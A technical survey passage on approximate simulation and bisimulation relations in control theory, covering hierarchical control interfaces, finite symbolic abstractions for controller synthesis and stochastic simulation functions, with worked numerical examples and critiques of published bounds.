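Tolerance in time also matters when engineers turn a hybrid model into software, because a program updates its variables in steps. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) studies this for Hybrid CSP, a language for processes that follow differential equations and exchange messages. Its approximate bisimulation relation has a precision ε for values and a tolerance τ for the duration of each move. If two processes are related, every value that one can reach lies within ε of a value that the other can reach.

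One approach replaces each differential equation x' = f(x) with the program "add τ·f(x) to x, then wait τ", which is Euler's method. Its error can grow with time, so the approach requires every equation to be stable, with all trajectories converging to one equilibrium point. After some time T, the true trajectory is within ε of that point, so the program can set x to the equilibrium and stop updating it. The error then only has to be small up to time T, and a short enough step τ ensures this.

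The error bound they use can require much shorter steps than necessary. For x' = −x, starting at x = 1 and running up to T = 5, the bound is about 74·τ, while for short steps the actual error is at most about 0.18·τ. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the bound requires a step of 0.0014, although 0.4 would be short enough.

Yan and colleagues also require the model to be robustly safe for the chosen tolerances. The program moves each mode's boundary outwards by ε before testing it, so a trajectory that crosses the true boundary and then stays within ε of it would end the mode in the model but not in the program. Robust safety presumably rules out such cases.

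If the equations are stable, an algorithm can also decide whether two processes that start from a given state are approximately bisimilar. But the distance between the labels of any two discrete actions is 0, so the relation, as defined, does not check whether matched messages used the same channel. A difference in channel matters to the relation only if it changes the values of the variables.

Xu, Talpin and colleagues (2025), in *HpC*, extend this kind of relation to processes that can send each other communication channels, so that their connections change as the system runs. In their case study, a train passes from one 5 km section of track to the next, and the first section's controller hands the train over by sending the next controller the channels for reading its position and speed and setting its acceleration. They use the relation to compare an ideal train with one whose acceleration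 is disturbed by up to 0.1 in either direction. They also prove, without assuming stability, that a program can approximate a differential equation to any precision over a fixed time.

Their relation is stricter about messages than that of Yan and colleagues. Except for exchanges inside a process, matched messages must use the same channel and carry exactly the same values. Sensor readings that differ only in the last decimal therefore count as different messages when sent outside the process, so every such measurement has the same problem as in exact simulation.

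Both relations also apply their time tolerance to each move separately, so delays can accumulate, as in Chatterjee and Prabhu's example. A controller that updates every second and one that updates every 1.01 seconds can be approximately bisimilar with a time tolerance of 0.01 seconds. After 3,600 updates, about an hour, the slower one is 36 seconds behind.

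## Controlling a complex system through a simpler one

Engineers can also use approximate simulation to design controllers. They plan on a simpler model and make the complicated system follow the plan to within ε. Girard and Pappas proposed this in *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations* (2006) and gave a theorem for linear systems in *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation* (2009). They call the complicated system the concrete system and the simpler model the abstract system.

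In verification, the simple model has to follow the detailed one, because otherwise it could miss unsafe behaviour. In control, the roles are reversed. The concrete system has to follow the abstract one, since the planner knows only what the abstract system will do. The rule that makes it follow is the interface. While the system runs, a computer repeats three steps:

1. The controller chooses an input v for the abstract system, based on the abstract state z.
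2. The computer calculates how v changes z.
3. The interface combines v, z and the measured state x of the concrete system into an input u for the concrete system.

The interface always has access to z and v, because the abstract system exists only in the computer. The neural network K of Nadali and colleagues is such an interface, learned from samples.

If the planned output stays more than ε away from every obstacle, the concrete output cannot touch one. The planner therefore widens every obstacle by ε and shrinks every target region by ε before looking for a plan. *Hierarchical synthesis of hybrid controllers from temporal logic specifications* (Fainekos, Girard and Pappas, 2007) does the same for tasks that involve sequences of events.

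Many robots have more than two control layers. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical arrangement in which the lowest layer controls the motors, the middle one plans trajectories between regions, and the top one decides which regions to visit and in what order. If each layer follows the one above it with a known precision, the precisions add up, as in any chain of models.

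### The interface for linear systems

Let the concrete system be x' = Ax + Bu with output Cx, and the abstract system z' = Fz + Gv with output Hz, where z usually has fewer variables than x. Girard and Pappas use the interface

u = Rv + Qz + K(x − Pz).

The matrix P assigns a target state Pz of the concrete system to every abstract state z. The interface steers x towards this target, which must satisfy two equations:

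- H = CP, so that the target has the same output as z;
- PF = AP + BQ, so that if v = 0 and the concrete system is at its target, the input u = Qz keeps it there while z moves.

Let e = x − Pz be the distance from the target. Inserting the interface into the two systems and using the second equation gives

e' = (A + BK)e + (BR − PG)v.

The first term describes how an existing error evolves. The designer chooses K to make this error decay, which is possible if the concrete system is stabilisable, meaning that feedback can drive its state to zero. The second term is the new error that the plan causes. The abstract input moves the target at the rate PGv, but the interface can push the concrete system only in the directions that B allows. R should therefore make BR as close to PG as possible.

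The simulation function is V = √(eᵀMe), where M satisfies

1. M ≥ CᵀC, and
2. (A + BK)ᵀM + M(A + BK) ≤ −2λM, for some λ > 0.

These are the conditions of the earlier quadratic method, with the feedback K added. With the plan's input included, V changes at a rate of at most

−λV + ‖√M(BR − PG)‖·|v|,

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. V therefore shrinks whenever it is above c·|v|, with c = ‖√M(BR − PG)‖/λ. This gives the theorem of Girard and Pappas:

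output gap ≤ max( V at the start, c · the largest |v| in the plan ).

The second condition is not a linear matrix inequality because it multiplies the unknowns K and M. It becomes one if we solve for N = M⁻¹ and L = KM⁻¹ instead, and then recover K = LM. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (Kurtz, Wensing and Lin, 2020) gives the resulting inequalities, which a semidefinite solver can handle.

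With an interface, the unstable parts of the two systems no longer have to match exactly, because feedback corrects any drift. For example, the state of x' = x + u moves away from zero if u = 0, but with a suitable feedback gain K it can follow a stable or stationary abstract system.

### A point that follows a point

Suppose a vehicle moves along a line, with position p and velocity s, and its input u is its acceleration:

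p' = s, s' = u, with output p.

For planning, a simpler model has only a position z, and its input v is its velocity:

z' = v, with output z.

The planner can change v at any time and by any amount within a speed limit. Each position z gets the target "at z, at rest", so P is the column (1, 0). Both equations hold with Q = 0. Take K = (−2, −3) and R = 1.5, which gives the interface

u = 1.5v − 2(p − z) − 3s.

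The vehicle accelerates in the planned direction, corrects its position error, and brakes in proportion to its speed. With the matrix M = [[10, 6], [6, 4]] and the position error g = p − z, the simulation function is

V = √(10g² + 12gs + 4s²) = √(g² + (3g + 2s)²).

The second form shows that V is at least |g|. Both conditions on M hold with λ = 1. The constant c equals √(10 − 12R + 4R²), which is smallest at R = 1.5, where c = 1. Without the term Rv, it would be about 3.2. If the vehicle starts at rest at the planned position, V starts at 0, and the theorem gives

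|p − z| ≤ the speed limit of the plan.

A speed limit of 0.2 metres per second therefore gives ε = 0.2 metres. If the plan keeps a constant speed, the vehicle ends up behind it by 0.75 times that speed. At the limit this gap is 0.15 metres, and no plan within the limit can make it larger, so the guarantee is fairly tight.

### What a faster plan costs

The table gives results for higher speed limits with the same interface. The last column gives the largest acceleration the vehicle may need, which occurs when a plan suddenly reverses at full speed.

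| Speed limit (m/s) | Guaranteed ε (m) | Largest actual gap (m) | Time for 10 m (s) | Largest acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 10 | 3 |

Using the same interface on each axis in a plane gives the same ε. Suppose a very small vehicle has to pass through a doorway one metre wide. At 0.2 m/s, the plan can go anywhere in the middle 60 centimetres. At 0.5 m/s, it must go through the exact centre, and at higher speeds the theorem cannot certify any plan through the doorway.

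A stiffer interface can reduce ε. If K = (−2k², −3k) and R = 1.5k, the guaranteed ε is the speed limit divided by k. But the largest acceleration then grows to 3k times the speed limit. If the vehicle's acceleration cannot exceed a, the stiffest interface it can use gives

ε = 3·(speed limit)²/a.

With limited acceleration, doubling the planned speed therefore quadruples ε.

A better interface could lower the factor 3, but not below 1. Suppose the plan moves at speed v until the vehicle has reached the same speed, and then instantly reverses. The vehicle needs 2v/a seconds to reverse too, and in that time its position shifts by 2v²/a relative to the plan. The maximum error is smallest if the vehicle is v²/a behind the plan before the reversal and ends up v²/a past it, so ε cannot be less than v²/a if the plan may reverse at any time.

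### Plans that cannot change abruptly

In *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same two systems to criticise the ordinary relation. A vehicle with limited acceleration cannot follow sudden changes in the planned velocity, so ε must be large for the relation to hold for every plan. They start from alternating simulation, which treats the controller's choices separately from the environment's.

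An ordinary relation contains pairs of states, and whether x and z form a pair does not depend on what the plan does next. But a vehicle moving at 1 m/s is a good match for a plan that moves at 1 m/s and a bad match for one that moves at −1 m/s. Huang and colleagues therefore use triples (x, z, v) that include the current abstract input. The target becomes

Pz + Sv, where CS = 0.

The condition CS = 0 ensures that the added term does not change the target's output. For the vehicle, S is the column (0, 1), so the target is now "at z, with velocity v" instead of "at z, at rest". The simulation function measures the distance from this new target, and the interface is

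u = K(x − Pz − Sv) + Qz + Rv.

A steady speed now causes no error, however high it is. Changes in v cause error because they change the target's velocity. With the K and M of the example above, the gap is at most twice the largest rate of change of v. If the vehicle starts on its target, a plan that changes its velocity by at most 0.1 m/s every second gives ε = 0.2 at any speed.

Their theorem also relaxes the equation PF = AP + BQ. If no P and Q satisfy it exactly, the mismatch adds an error proportional to the size of the abstract state z, which is acceptable as long as z stays bounded.

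The case study uses ε = 0.5, K = (−1.3298, −1.4108) and λ = 0.25, and limits the rate of change of v to 0.0486. The theorem would allow about 0.061, but the lower limit keeps V below 0.4 and leaves a margin of 0.1 for sudden jumps in v. A jump adds up to 2.06 times its size to V, so jumps of up to 0.0486 are also possible once any larger initial error has died away.

Huang and colleagues ran two simulations. In the first, the plan moves from 40.1 towards 0, and its controller switches between four gains, which makes v jump by up to 0.02. The gap stays below 0.5. This run does not show that the new relation is necessary. The planned speed never exceeds about 0.04, so if the vehicle starts at rest, the ordinary theorem already guarantees a gap of about 0.3 with the same K and M.

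In the second simulation, which is a better test, the planned velocity rises by 0.02 per second for 50 seconds and then stays at 1. The new relation guarantees a gap of at most 0.5, with an acceleration of at most 0.569. Huang and colleagues report that the gap exceeded 0.5 when they used the ordinary method on this plan, and that no ordinary relation with ε = 0.5 exists. The reversal argument above supports the second claim, because a speed of 1 and an acceleration of 0.569 require ε to be at least 1/0.569, or about 1.76.

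The improvement comes from the proof and not from a new kind of control law. For the vehicle, their interface is

u = −1.3298(p − z) − 1.4108(s − v),

which has the form of Girard and Pappas with R = 1.4108. The ordinary theorem covers this interface too, but for speeds up to 1 it guarantees only ε = 12, because it has to allow for plans that reverse abruptly.

In return, the planner must limit how fast v changes. The ordinary relation must hold under every abstract input, while the new definition requires only that some input keeps a triple in the relation. For the vehicle, this limit removes much of the simplification. A point whose velocity changes at a limited rate has limited acceleration, so apart from the small jumps, it is the concrete system with a lower acceleration limit. The simplification is greater if the concrete system has many more variables than the abstract one.

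### Wind, pushes and footsteps

The theorem of Girard and Pappas assumes that nothing except the interface acts on the concrete system. Kurtz and colleagues add a disturbance d to it:

x' = Ax + Bu + Dd.

The interface and the simulation function stay the same, but the bound gets an extra term:

output gap ≤ max( V at the start, c · largest |v| + ‖√M·D‖/λ · largest |d| ).

In one simulated test, a robot moving in a plane has to go through a narrow passage. The robot's input is the rate of change of its acceleration, so its state has six variables, while the abstract robot has only a position and moves at any velocity the planner chooses. Without disturbances, ε, the bound on the distance between the two robots, is 0.2258. When a constant disturbance, such as a steady wind, was added and ε was left unchanged, the robot left its predicted region and hit the walls several times. Accounting for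 the disturbance raises ε to 0.6767, and with this value the robot reached the goal along a more cautious route. The larger ε also means the planner can only use passages at least 1.35 wide, up from 0.45.

Kurtz and others had already applied approximate simulation to legged robots in 2019, but a foot hitting the ground creates a very large force for a very short time, so d has no useful limit. Kurtz and colleagues later modeled each impact as an instantaneous jump in the state, which raises V by at most b. V then decays until the next impact. They concluded that if impacts are at least 1/λ apart, the total error is no larger than after a single impact. For shorter intervals T, they multiplied b by 1/(λT).

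The proof contains a mistake that makes these bounds too small. It assumes that V keeps falling at its initial speed between impacts, but V falls more slowly as it gets smaller. After a time of 1/λ, about 37% of the increase is still there when the next impact arrives. With regular impacts, the increases build up to

b / (1 − e^(−λT)),

which is 1.58·b when T = 1/λ. In their simulation, the robot receives a push every 2.5 seconds and λ is 1.1, so the error is small: the correct ε is about 0.71 instead of the published 0.678. It matters more for a robot that takes quick steps. With the same λ and two steps per second, b should be multiplied by about 2.4, while the published formula gives 1.8.

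### Nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems, no general method produces both an interface and a simulation function. In 2019, Smith, Yin and Arcak used sum-of-squares programming to construct abstractions of such systems. Other work covers systems that are close to linear. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (2022) covers systems that follow different linear equations in different regions, and its interface uses separate matrices for each region. Chen's *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) covers linear models with algebraic constraints, which are common in industrial processes.

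*Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Niu, Girard and Scarciotti, 2026) generalises the linear theorem to nonlinear systems. Functions p(z) and l(z) replace Pz and Qz, and a nonlinear feedback law replaces K. This law must make any trajectory of the concrete system converge to any other, which is a weaker condition than incremental stability because it allows corrective feedback.

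The equation PF = AP + BQ becomes a partial differential equation for p, which is hard to solve when the concrete system has many variables. Niu and colleagues point out that if the abstract state stays constant whenever v = 0, then p(z) only has to be an equilibrium of the concrete system, which can be found with ordinary algebra instead. The plan then moves the concrete system from one equilibrium to another.

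One application is a Ćuk converter, an electronic circuit that turns a 12-volt supply into an adjustable negative voltage. The circuit has four variables, two currents and two voltages. Its input is the duty cycle, the fraction of time that a switch spends in one of its two positions. The abstract system has a single variable z, between 0 and 0.95, which represents the duty cycle. The state p(z) is the one the circuit settles into if the duty cycle stays at z. The interface sets the duty cycle to z plus a correction that depends on v.

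In the simulation, the converter had to produce six different voltages between −4 and −81 volts, one after another. The output followed the plan with a small error, but the guaranteed bound ε on that error was 1,453 volts, which is useless because the intended output range is only 120 volts wide. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight. They explain that they computed it at z = 0.95, where a given v moves the target state p(z) fastest, although the abstract system is generally not near that point, and that they ignored the correction term in the interface.

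The bound is proportional to the largest |v| in the plan, which was 60. A slower plan would make it useful, but a bound of 5 volts would require |v| to stay at or below about 0.21. The change from −19 to −81 volts would then take nearly a quarter of an hour instead of about three seconds.

The choice of abstract system already makes the bound much smaller. In a first version, v was the rate of change of z, and the factor that multiplies |v| in the bound was about 140 times larger. In the final version, the rate of change of z is v times a function of z that becomes very small near z = 0.95. A limit on |v| then lets z change quickly where the target state p(z) changes little with z, but only slowly where p(z) is sensitive to z. The same idea would help with other nonlinear systems, because a single speed limit for the whole range has to be low enough for the most sensitive point.

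### Goals that the abstract system cannot reach

An abstract system can have a small ε and still be useless for planning. For example, a model that never moves is easy to follow exactly. Girard and Pappas therefore also require the abstract system to be able to reproduce every output trajectory of the concrete one. For linear systems, this means every concrete state must be the sum of a target Pz and a state with zero output. The vehicle meets this condition because its position comes from the target and its velocity does not appear in the output.

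Niu and colleagues extended the requirement to nonlinear systems and tested it on the converter. They drove the converter with an arbitrary duty cycle and used its state to calculate a matching input for the abstract system. The two outputs were identical throughout, although the abstract system has one variable and the converter has four.

This property holds only if v is unlimited, but the guarantee on ε requires a limit on v. In the vehicle example, without a speed limit, the abstract point can copy every movement of the vehicle, but no finite ε holds for all plans. With a limit of 0.2 m/s, ε is 0.2, but the abstract point needs 50 seconds to travel 10 metres. If the task has a deadline of 30 seconds, the planner will find no solution, even though the vehicle could easily arrive in time.

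Niu and colleagues consider the requirement less important than the bound on the gap, and note that most work on this method omits it. Without it, a plan that works on the abstract system also works on the concrete one to within ε, but failing to find a plan on the abstract system does not prove that the concrete system cannot reach the goal.

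## Finite models for automatic controller synthesis

The abstract systems of the previous section are smaller than the concrete ones but still have continuous states, so a computer can't simply search them for the plan. It can if the abstract system has only finitely many states and inputs. Engineers call such a system a finite abstraction or a symbolic model, and usually build it from a grid.

### From an equation to a table

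Take x' = −x + u, where the state x and the input u both lie between −1 and 1. Four steps turn this equation into a table:

1. Choose a sampling time, say one second, and let the controller change u only once per second. One move then takes x to 0.368x + 0.632u.
2. Divide the range of x into 16 cells of width 0.125 and keep only their midpoints as states.
3. Keep only a few inputs, say −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.
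4. For each of the 80 combinations of state and input, compute the state one second later and round it to the nearest midpoint.

From 0.5625 with u = −0.5, the exact next state is −0.109. The nearest midpoint is −0.0625, so the table lists it as the successor, with a rounding error of 0.047.

To keep the system inside a permitted region, the computer starts with all grid states in the region. It repeatedly deletes states from which every input leads out of the remaining set, until no such states are left. This process ends because there are finitely many states. Every remaining state has at least one input that keeps the system in the region, and the controller may use any such input. To reach a target, the computer looks for a shortest path through the table. It can combine both searches for more complicated tasks.

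### How fine the grid must be

The real system then receives the inputs chosen for the table, and the question is how far its state x can drift from the grid state q. Both follow the same equation under the same input, except that q is rounded after every move. If the rounding error is at most η, the difference e = x − q satisfies

|next e| ≤ e^(−1)·|e| + η.

A gap of at most ε therefore stays at most ε if e^(−1)·ε + η ≤ ε, or

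η ≤ (1 − e^(−1))·ε.

Rounding acts here like the bounded disturbance in the earlier discrete examples. For ε = 0.1, η can be up to about 0.063. Each cell can be 2η wide, so 16 cells cover the interval from −1 to 1.

With n such variables, the grid has 16^n states. The table shows how this number grows with n and how it changes when ε or the sampling time is smaller.

| Variables | ε = 0.1, sampling every 1 s | ε = 0.05, sampling every 1 s | ε = 0.1, sampling every 0.1 s |
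|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 106 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 1.2 million |
| 6 | 16.8 million | 1.1 billion | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^20 |

With ten variables and the coarsest setting, storing one byte per state would take more than a terabyte. Halving ε multiplies the number of states by 2^n.

More frequent sampling requires a finer grid because earlier rounding errors have less time to decay before the next rounding. Slower sampling makes the finite model smaller, but the controller reacts more slowly. The model also does not describe the state between samples.

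The condition on η does not depend on the spacing of the input grid, because every input in the table can also be applied to the real system. A coarse input grid can make the search miss a controller, but it cannot invalidate one that the search finds. If the table must also match every transition of the real system, the real inputs have to be rounded to the grid too. An input error of at most μ then adds at most 0.632μ to the state error at each step, and the condition becomes η ≤ (1 − e^(−1))·(ε − μ).

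### Incrementally stable systems in general

The argument needs only one property of x' = −x + u, namely that trajectories under the same input converge. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, prove the general result. Let β(r, t) bound the distance after time t between two trajectories that start r apart and receive the same input. In an incrementally stable system, β falls to zero as t grows. Let γ(μ) bound the effect of an input error μ. If the inputs are constant between samples and the sampling time is τ, the system and its table are approximately bisimilar with precision ε whenever

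β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η ≤ ε.

For x' = −x + u, β(ε, τ) is e^(−τ)·ε, which gives the condition derived above. The theorem applies if the sampling time is long enough for β(ε, τ) to fall below ε, because the grid can then always be made fine enough. The model has finitely many states if the system stays in a bounded region. Numerical errors in computing the next state do no harm if the designer counts them as part of the rounding error.

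Pola and colleagues demonstrate the method on a pendulum with friction, whose angle and speed lie between −1 and 1. A sampling time of two seconds and a grid spacing of 0.4 give a finite model with 25 states but about 20,000 inputs. A search of the model finds two motions, a small swing between −0.4 and 0 and a larger one between −0.4 and 0.4, and the controller performs them in a prescribed order. In a simulation of 12 steps, the angle and speed were within 0.25 of their planned values at every sample.

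The theorem does not guarantee this precision, because the published β decays too fast. It decays at 2.08 per second, but near the hanging position, one component of the pendulum's motion decays at only 0.35 per second. After two seconds, a small difference between two trajectories can still be half its original size, while the published β allows only about a tenth. With the true decay rate, the theorem cannot guarantee an ε below about 0.5 for this grid.

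*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) treats systems whose controller only chooses among several modes, so the inputs are already finite. It bounds a Lyapunov function V(x, q), rather than the distance between x and q, and V decays at some rate κ in every mode. Because V decays from the first moment, the method works for any sampling time τ. If V is the distance itself, the condition is η ≤ (1 − e^(−κτ))·ε.

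Their main example is a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by opening and closing a switch. Its two variables are a current and a voltage, and the effect of their initial values fades very slowly, with κ = 0.014. At a sampling time of 0.5, the rounding error must be at most ε/145. Their first experiment used a grid that gives a precision of ε = 2.6. The task was to keep the current between 1.3 and 1.7 and the rescaled voltage between 5.7 and 5.8, so they acknowledge that this precision is useless in practice. For ε = 0.1, the grid would need about a million states per unit of area. Sampling ten times less often would reduce this number about ninetyfold, but the converter could then switch only a tenth as often.

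Switching quickly between stable modes can make a system unstable, and there may be no single V that works for all modes. When no such V exists, Girard and colleagues use a separate function for each mode and require a minimum time between switches. For example, if the functions decay at a rate of 0.5 per second and a switch can at most double their value, each mode must last more than 1.39 seconds. The table must also record the current mode and the time since the last switch, which multiplies the number of states.

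### When the environment also chooses

Approximate bisimulation is the wrong guarantee for a system with a disturbance, because the controller alone no longer determines where the system goes. Pola and Tabuada (2007) show this in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, using a system with a control u between 1 and 2 and a disturbance v between 0.4 and 1. They print the equation as x' = −2x + uv, but their numbers fit x' = −2x + 2uv, which I use here.

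 Starting from x = 0, one second then takes the state to 0.865·uv.

The finite model has three states with outputs 0, 1 and 2, and it is approximately bisimilar to the real system with ε = 0.6. The task is to get from state 0 to state 1 or 2 in one move, so the real state x must reach at least 0.4. The model's transition table contains a move from 0 to 1. Approximate bisimulation requires only that some control u and disturbance v reproduce this move, and u = 1 with v = 1 does, since x reaches 0.865. But the controller chooses only u. If it chooses u = 1 and v turns out to be 0.4, x reaches only 0.346 and the task fails. With u = 2, x reaches at least 0.692 whatever v is. Approximate bisimulation does not distinguish between these two controls, because it treats the disturbance as if the controller chose it too.

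Alternating simulation separates the two choices. A set R of pairs of a concrete state x1 and an abstract state x2 is an approximate alternating simulation relation with precision ε if two things hold for every pair in it:

1. the outputs of x1 and x2 are at most ε apart;
2. for every abstract input u2 there is a concrete input u1 such that, for every state x1′ the concrete system may reach under u1, the abstract system may reach under u2 some state x2′ that forms a pair with x1′ in R.

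In controller synthesis, the concrete system must match the abstract system's controls and the abstract system must match the concrete system's disturbances, whereas in verification the abstract system must match everything the concrete system does. The abstract system may therefore offer fewer inputs than the concrete one and allow more outcomes for each input. Both differences make the controller's task harder, so a controller that works on the abstract system also works on the concrete one, to within ε. Every initial state of the concrete system also needs a related abstract state, unless the designer can choose where the system starts.

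Concluding from a failed search that the real system has no controller requires the same condition with the two systems swapped. Pola and Tabuada use the term alternating approximate bisimulation for a relation that satisfies both conditions. They prove that, for any ε, every incrementally stable system whose inputs and disturbances come from closed and bounded sets has a countable model related to it in this way. The model represents each control by the grid points near the set of states the system could reach under that control, depending on the disturbance. These sets are hard to compute in general, but good approximations exist for linear systems.

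### What the controller has to know while it runs

At every step, a controller built from an alternating simulation looks up the abstract input for the current abstract state, finds and applies a matching concrete input, measures the new concrete state, and looks for an abstract successor related to it. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, raise two objections to this design. The controller needs exact state measurements, which real sensors do not provide, and it must store the whole abstraction, which may have millions of transitions.

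Simply rounding the measured state to the nearest grid state does not solve the problem. In the example x' = −x + u, applying u = −0.5 for one second takes states in the cell from 0.5 to 0.625 to values between −0.132 and −0.086. Some of them land in the cell below −0.125 and others in the cell above it. The table lists only the upper cell, so if the controller rounds its measurements, the system can reach a state that the plan does not cover.

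A feedback refinement relation removes this difficulty by being stricter. For every related pair of states, two conditions must hold:

1. every input available in the abstract state is also available in the concrete state;
2. if the concrete system moves under such an input, every abstract state related to its new state is a successor in the abstract system under the same input.

This relation requires all suitable abstract successors, whereas alternating simulation requires only one. In the example, the table must list both cells as possible successors. In the simplest case, which *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) uses, a concrete state is related to every cell that contains it. The controller then needs only a list with one input for each cell and a sensor that reports the cell. It runs without the abstraction, and errors cannot build up because each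 measurement locates the state again.

Reissig and colleagues prove that a feedback refinement relation is both necessary and sufficient for this simple kind of controller to work. However, extra successors make the abstract task harder, so a search may fail even when a controller exists. The controller also needs at least a coarse measurement of every variable.

Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015), in *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis*, study linear systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. They run a model with the finished controller on a computer, and estimate the real state with an observer, a copy of the system's equations that corrects itself when its predicted measurements are wrong. An interface steers the estimated state towards the model's state. If the errors of both the observer and the interface decay, the gap between the model and the real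 system stays bounded. They tested the method on a smart building with few sensors.

### Systems that amplify small differences

The theorems for incrementally stable systems cannot extend to all systems. Pola and colleagues show that x' = x has no approximately bisimilar model with countably many states, however large ε is. There are uncountably many real numbers, so two different starting points must be related to the same state of the model. A run from that state would have to stay within ε of both trajectories, which is impossible because they move apart exponentially.

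*Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2010) uses a weaker relation that does not require the abstract system to be as precise as the real one. The table lists every grid point that a nearby real state might reach, instead of rounding the next state to a single grid point. The list may be an overestimate, so the method does not need the exact set. This gives an approximate alternating simulation in the direction that carries controllers over to the real system, for any nonlinear system whose behaviour matters only in a bounded region.

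An abstraction is sound if any controller found for it yields a controller for the real system. It is complete if, in addition, a controller exists for the abstraction whenever one exists for the real system. If an abstraction is sound but not complete, a failed search can mean that no controller exists for the real system or that the grid is too coarse.

For the system x' = x + u, the grid limits which controllers a search can find. Under a constant input, a cell of width 0.125 grows to a width of 0.34 in one second and can then overlap up to four cells. If all states in a cell get the same input, no controller can guarantee that x stays in an interval narrower than 0.34, although one that measures x exactly could hold it at zero. This limit is proportional to the cell width.

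An interface can remove the stretching. Let c be the midpoint of the cell, and let the real system use

u = v − 1.58·(x − c),

held constant for one second, where v is the input from the table. One second later, the correction exactly cancels the growth of x − c, and every state in the cell arrives at the same point. The table needs only one successor for each input, but the controller has to measure x exactly and reserve up to 0.1 of its input range for the correction.

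*Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* shows that each simulation relation corresponds to a way of building the controller. A relation holds between a concrete and an abstract system exactly when a certain kind of interface works for every abstract controller. Earlier work had proved both directions only for feedback refinement, whose interface copies the abstract input. The new proof treats the concrete system and its interface as one system and shows that this combined system always has a feedback refinement relation with the abstraction. Engineers can therefore choose a relation based on what their sensors and actuators allow.

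### Avoiding the full grid

The number of grid states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so one approach is to reduce the number of variables first. Suppose a continuous abstraction with two variables follows a ten-variable system to within 0.05, and a grid follows the small system to within another 0.05. If the small system's variables behave like x' = −x + u, the grid has 32² = 1,024 states instead of 10^12, and the total tolerance is still 0.1.

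Another approach replaces the grid with a record of recent inputs, which nearly determine the state if trajectories converge quickly. In a system with two modes where every variable lies between −1 and 1 and differences between trajectories decay at rate 1, the starting point contributes at most 0.05 after three one-second moves. The last three modes can then serve as the abstract state, which gives only eight states however many variables there are. *Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) develops such a method for systems with random disturbances and gives a criterion for choosing between it and a grid. For the boost converter a grid is better, because differences fade so slowly that the abstract state would have to record about 330 moves before they shrink to a tenth.

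Engineers can build a separate table for each subsystem in a network. Suppose ten variables form a ring, and in each step every variable becomes the sum of 0.37 times its old value, 0.1 times its neighbour's value and a control input. For ε = 0.1, each variable needs 19 cells. A grid for the whole ring has about 6 × 10^12 states, while ten separate grids have 190 in total. Each small table must also list the outcomes for every value of the neighbour, so it covers 361 combinations for each control input.

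The subsystems' errors now affect one another, as in Girard's composition theorem. Most methods limit this with a small-gain condition like his or with dissipativity theory. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the value that one subsystem's table uses for its neighbour differ from the neighbour's actual value by up to a fixed tolerance. Earlier methods mostly gave one-directional relations, but this one gives approximate bisimulation for networks of incrementally stable nonlinear subsystems. The paper includes an application to traffic congestion control.

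Smaller tables save memory only if the search also works on one subsystem at a time, because a search over all ten subsystems has to cover the 6 × 10^12 combinations again. In a separate search, each subsystem's controller has to succeed for every value its neighbour might take, or every value within limits that the neighbour's own controller guarantees. This is harder than the original task, which may be solvable only if the subsystems cooperate.

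### Tables from data

Filling in a finite model's transition table normally requires equations for the system. Many methods use random samples instead, but the samples must be independent, so each trajectory provides only one, and some applications need millions of trajectories. In *Abstraction-based Control of Unknown Continuous-Space Models with Just Two Trajectories*, Samari, Zaker and Lavaei (2024) need only two trajectories for systems whose next state is a polynomial in the current state plus a linear term in the input. The coefficients may be unknown, but the user must know an upper limit on the polynomial's degree.

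From two recorded trajectories that are varied enough, a sum-of-squares program finds both an interface and an alternating simulation function S. This function is at least α times the squared distance between x and its abstract partner. In the simplest case, one step takes S to at most γS + ψ, where γ is below 1 and ψ comes from the rounding. The precision is then slightly more than

√( ψ / (α·(1 − γ)) ),

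which is the same balance between new errors and the decay of old ones as for x' = −x + u.

The two trajectories show that the table stays close to the system, but the table still has to be filled in. Samari and colleagues do this by starting the unknown system in every grid state under every grid input and rounding the result. This takes 80 experiments for one variable with 16 states and five inputs, but more than 80 million for six variables with the same grid. So many experiments are practical only in a simulator, as with the method of Nadali and colleagues.

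## Random systems: tolerance in distance and in probability

So far, every disturbance has stayed within a known limit. Random noise often has no limit. Take the scalar pair from earlier sections, but let w be random:

T1: x+ = 0.5x + w, and T2: z+ = 0.5z.

At every step, w takes a new value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Each step still halves the old gap, but w can be arbitrarily large. For any finite ε, the gap will eventually exceed ε, so no approximate simulation relation exists.

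T2 is still a good model, because in the long run the gap exceeds 0.2 in about one of every 1,900 steps and 0.5 in about one of every 2 × 10^17. A useful guarantee for such systems has to include a probability as well as a distance.

### A function that does not increase on average

Julius and Pappas (2009), in *Approximations of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, relax the simulation function so that it only has to hold on average. With quadratic functions, it is convenient to bound the square of the gap. V is then a stochastic simulation function if

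1. V is at least the squared output gap, and
2. for every input of T1, T2 has an input under which the expected value of V never increases.

It follows that

P(the output gap ever reaches ε) ≤ V(start)/ε².

To see why, suppose both systems stop as soon as V reaches ε². If this happens with probability p, the average of V over all runs is at least p·ε². This average cannot exceed V(start), so p is at most V(start)/ε².

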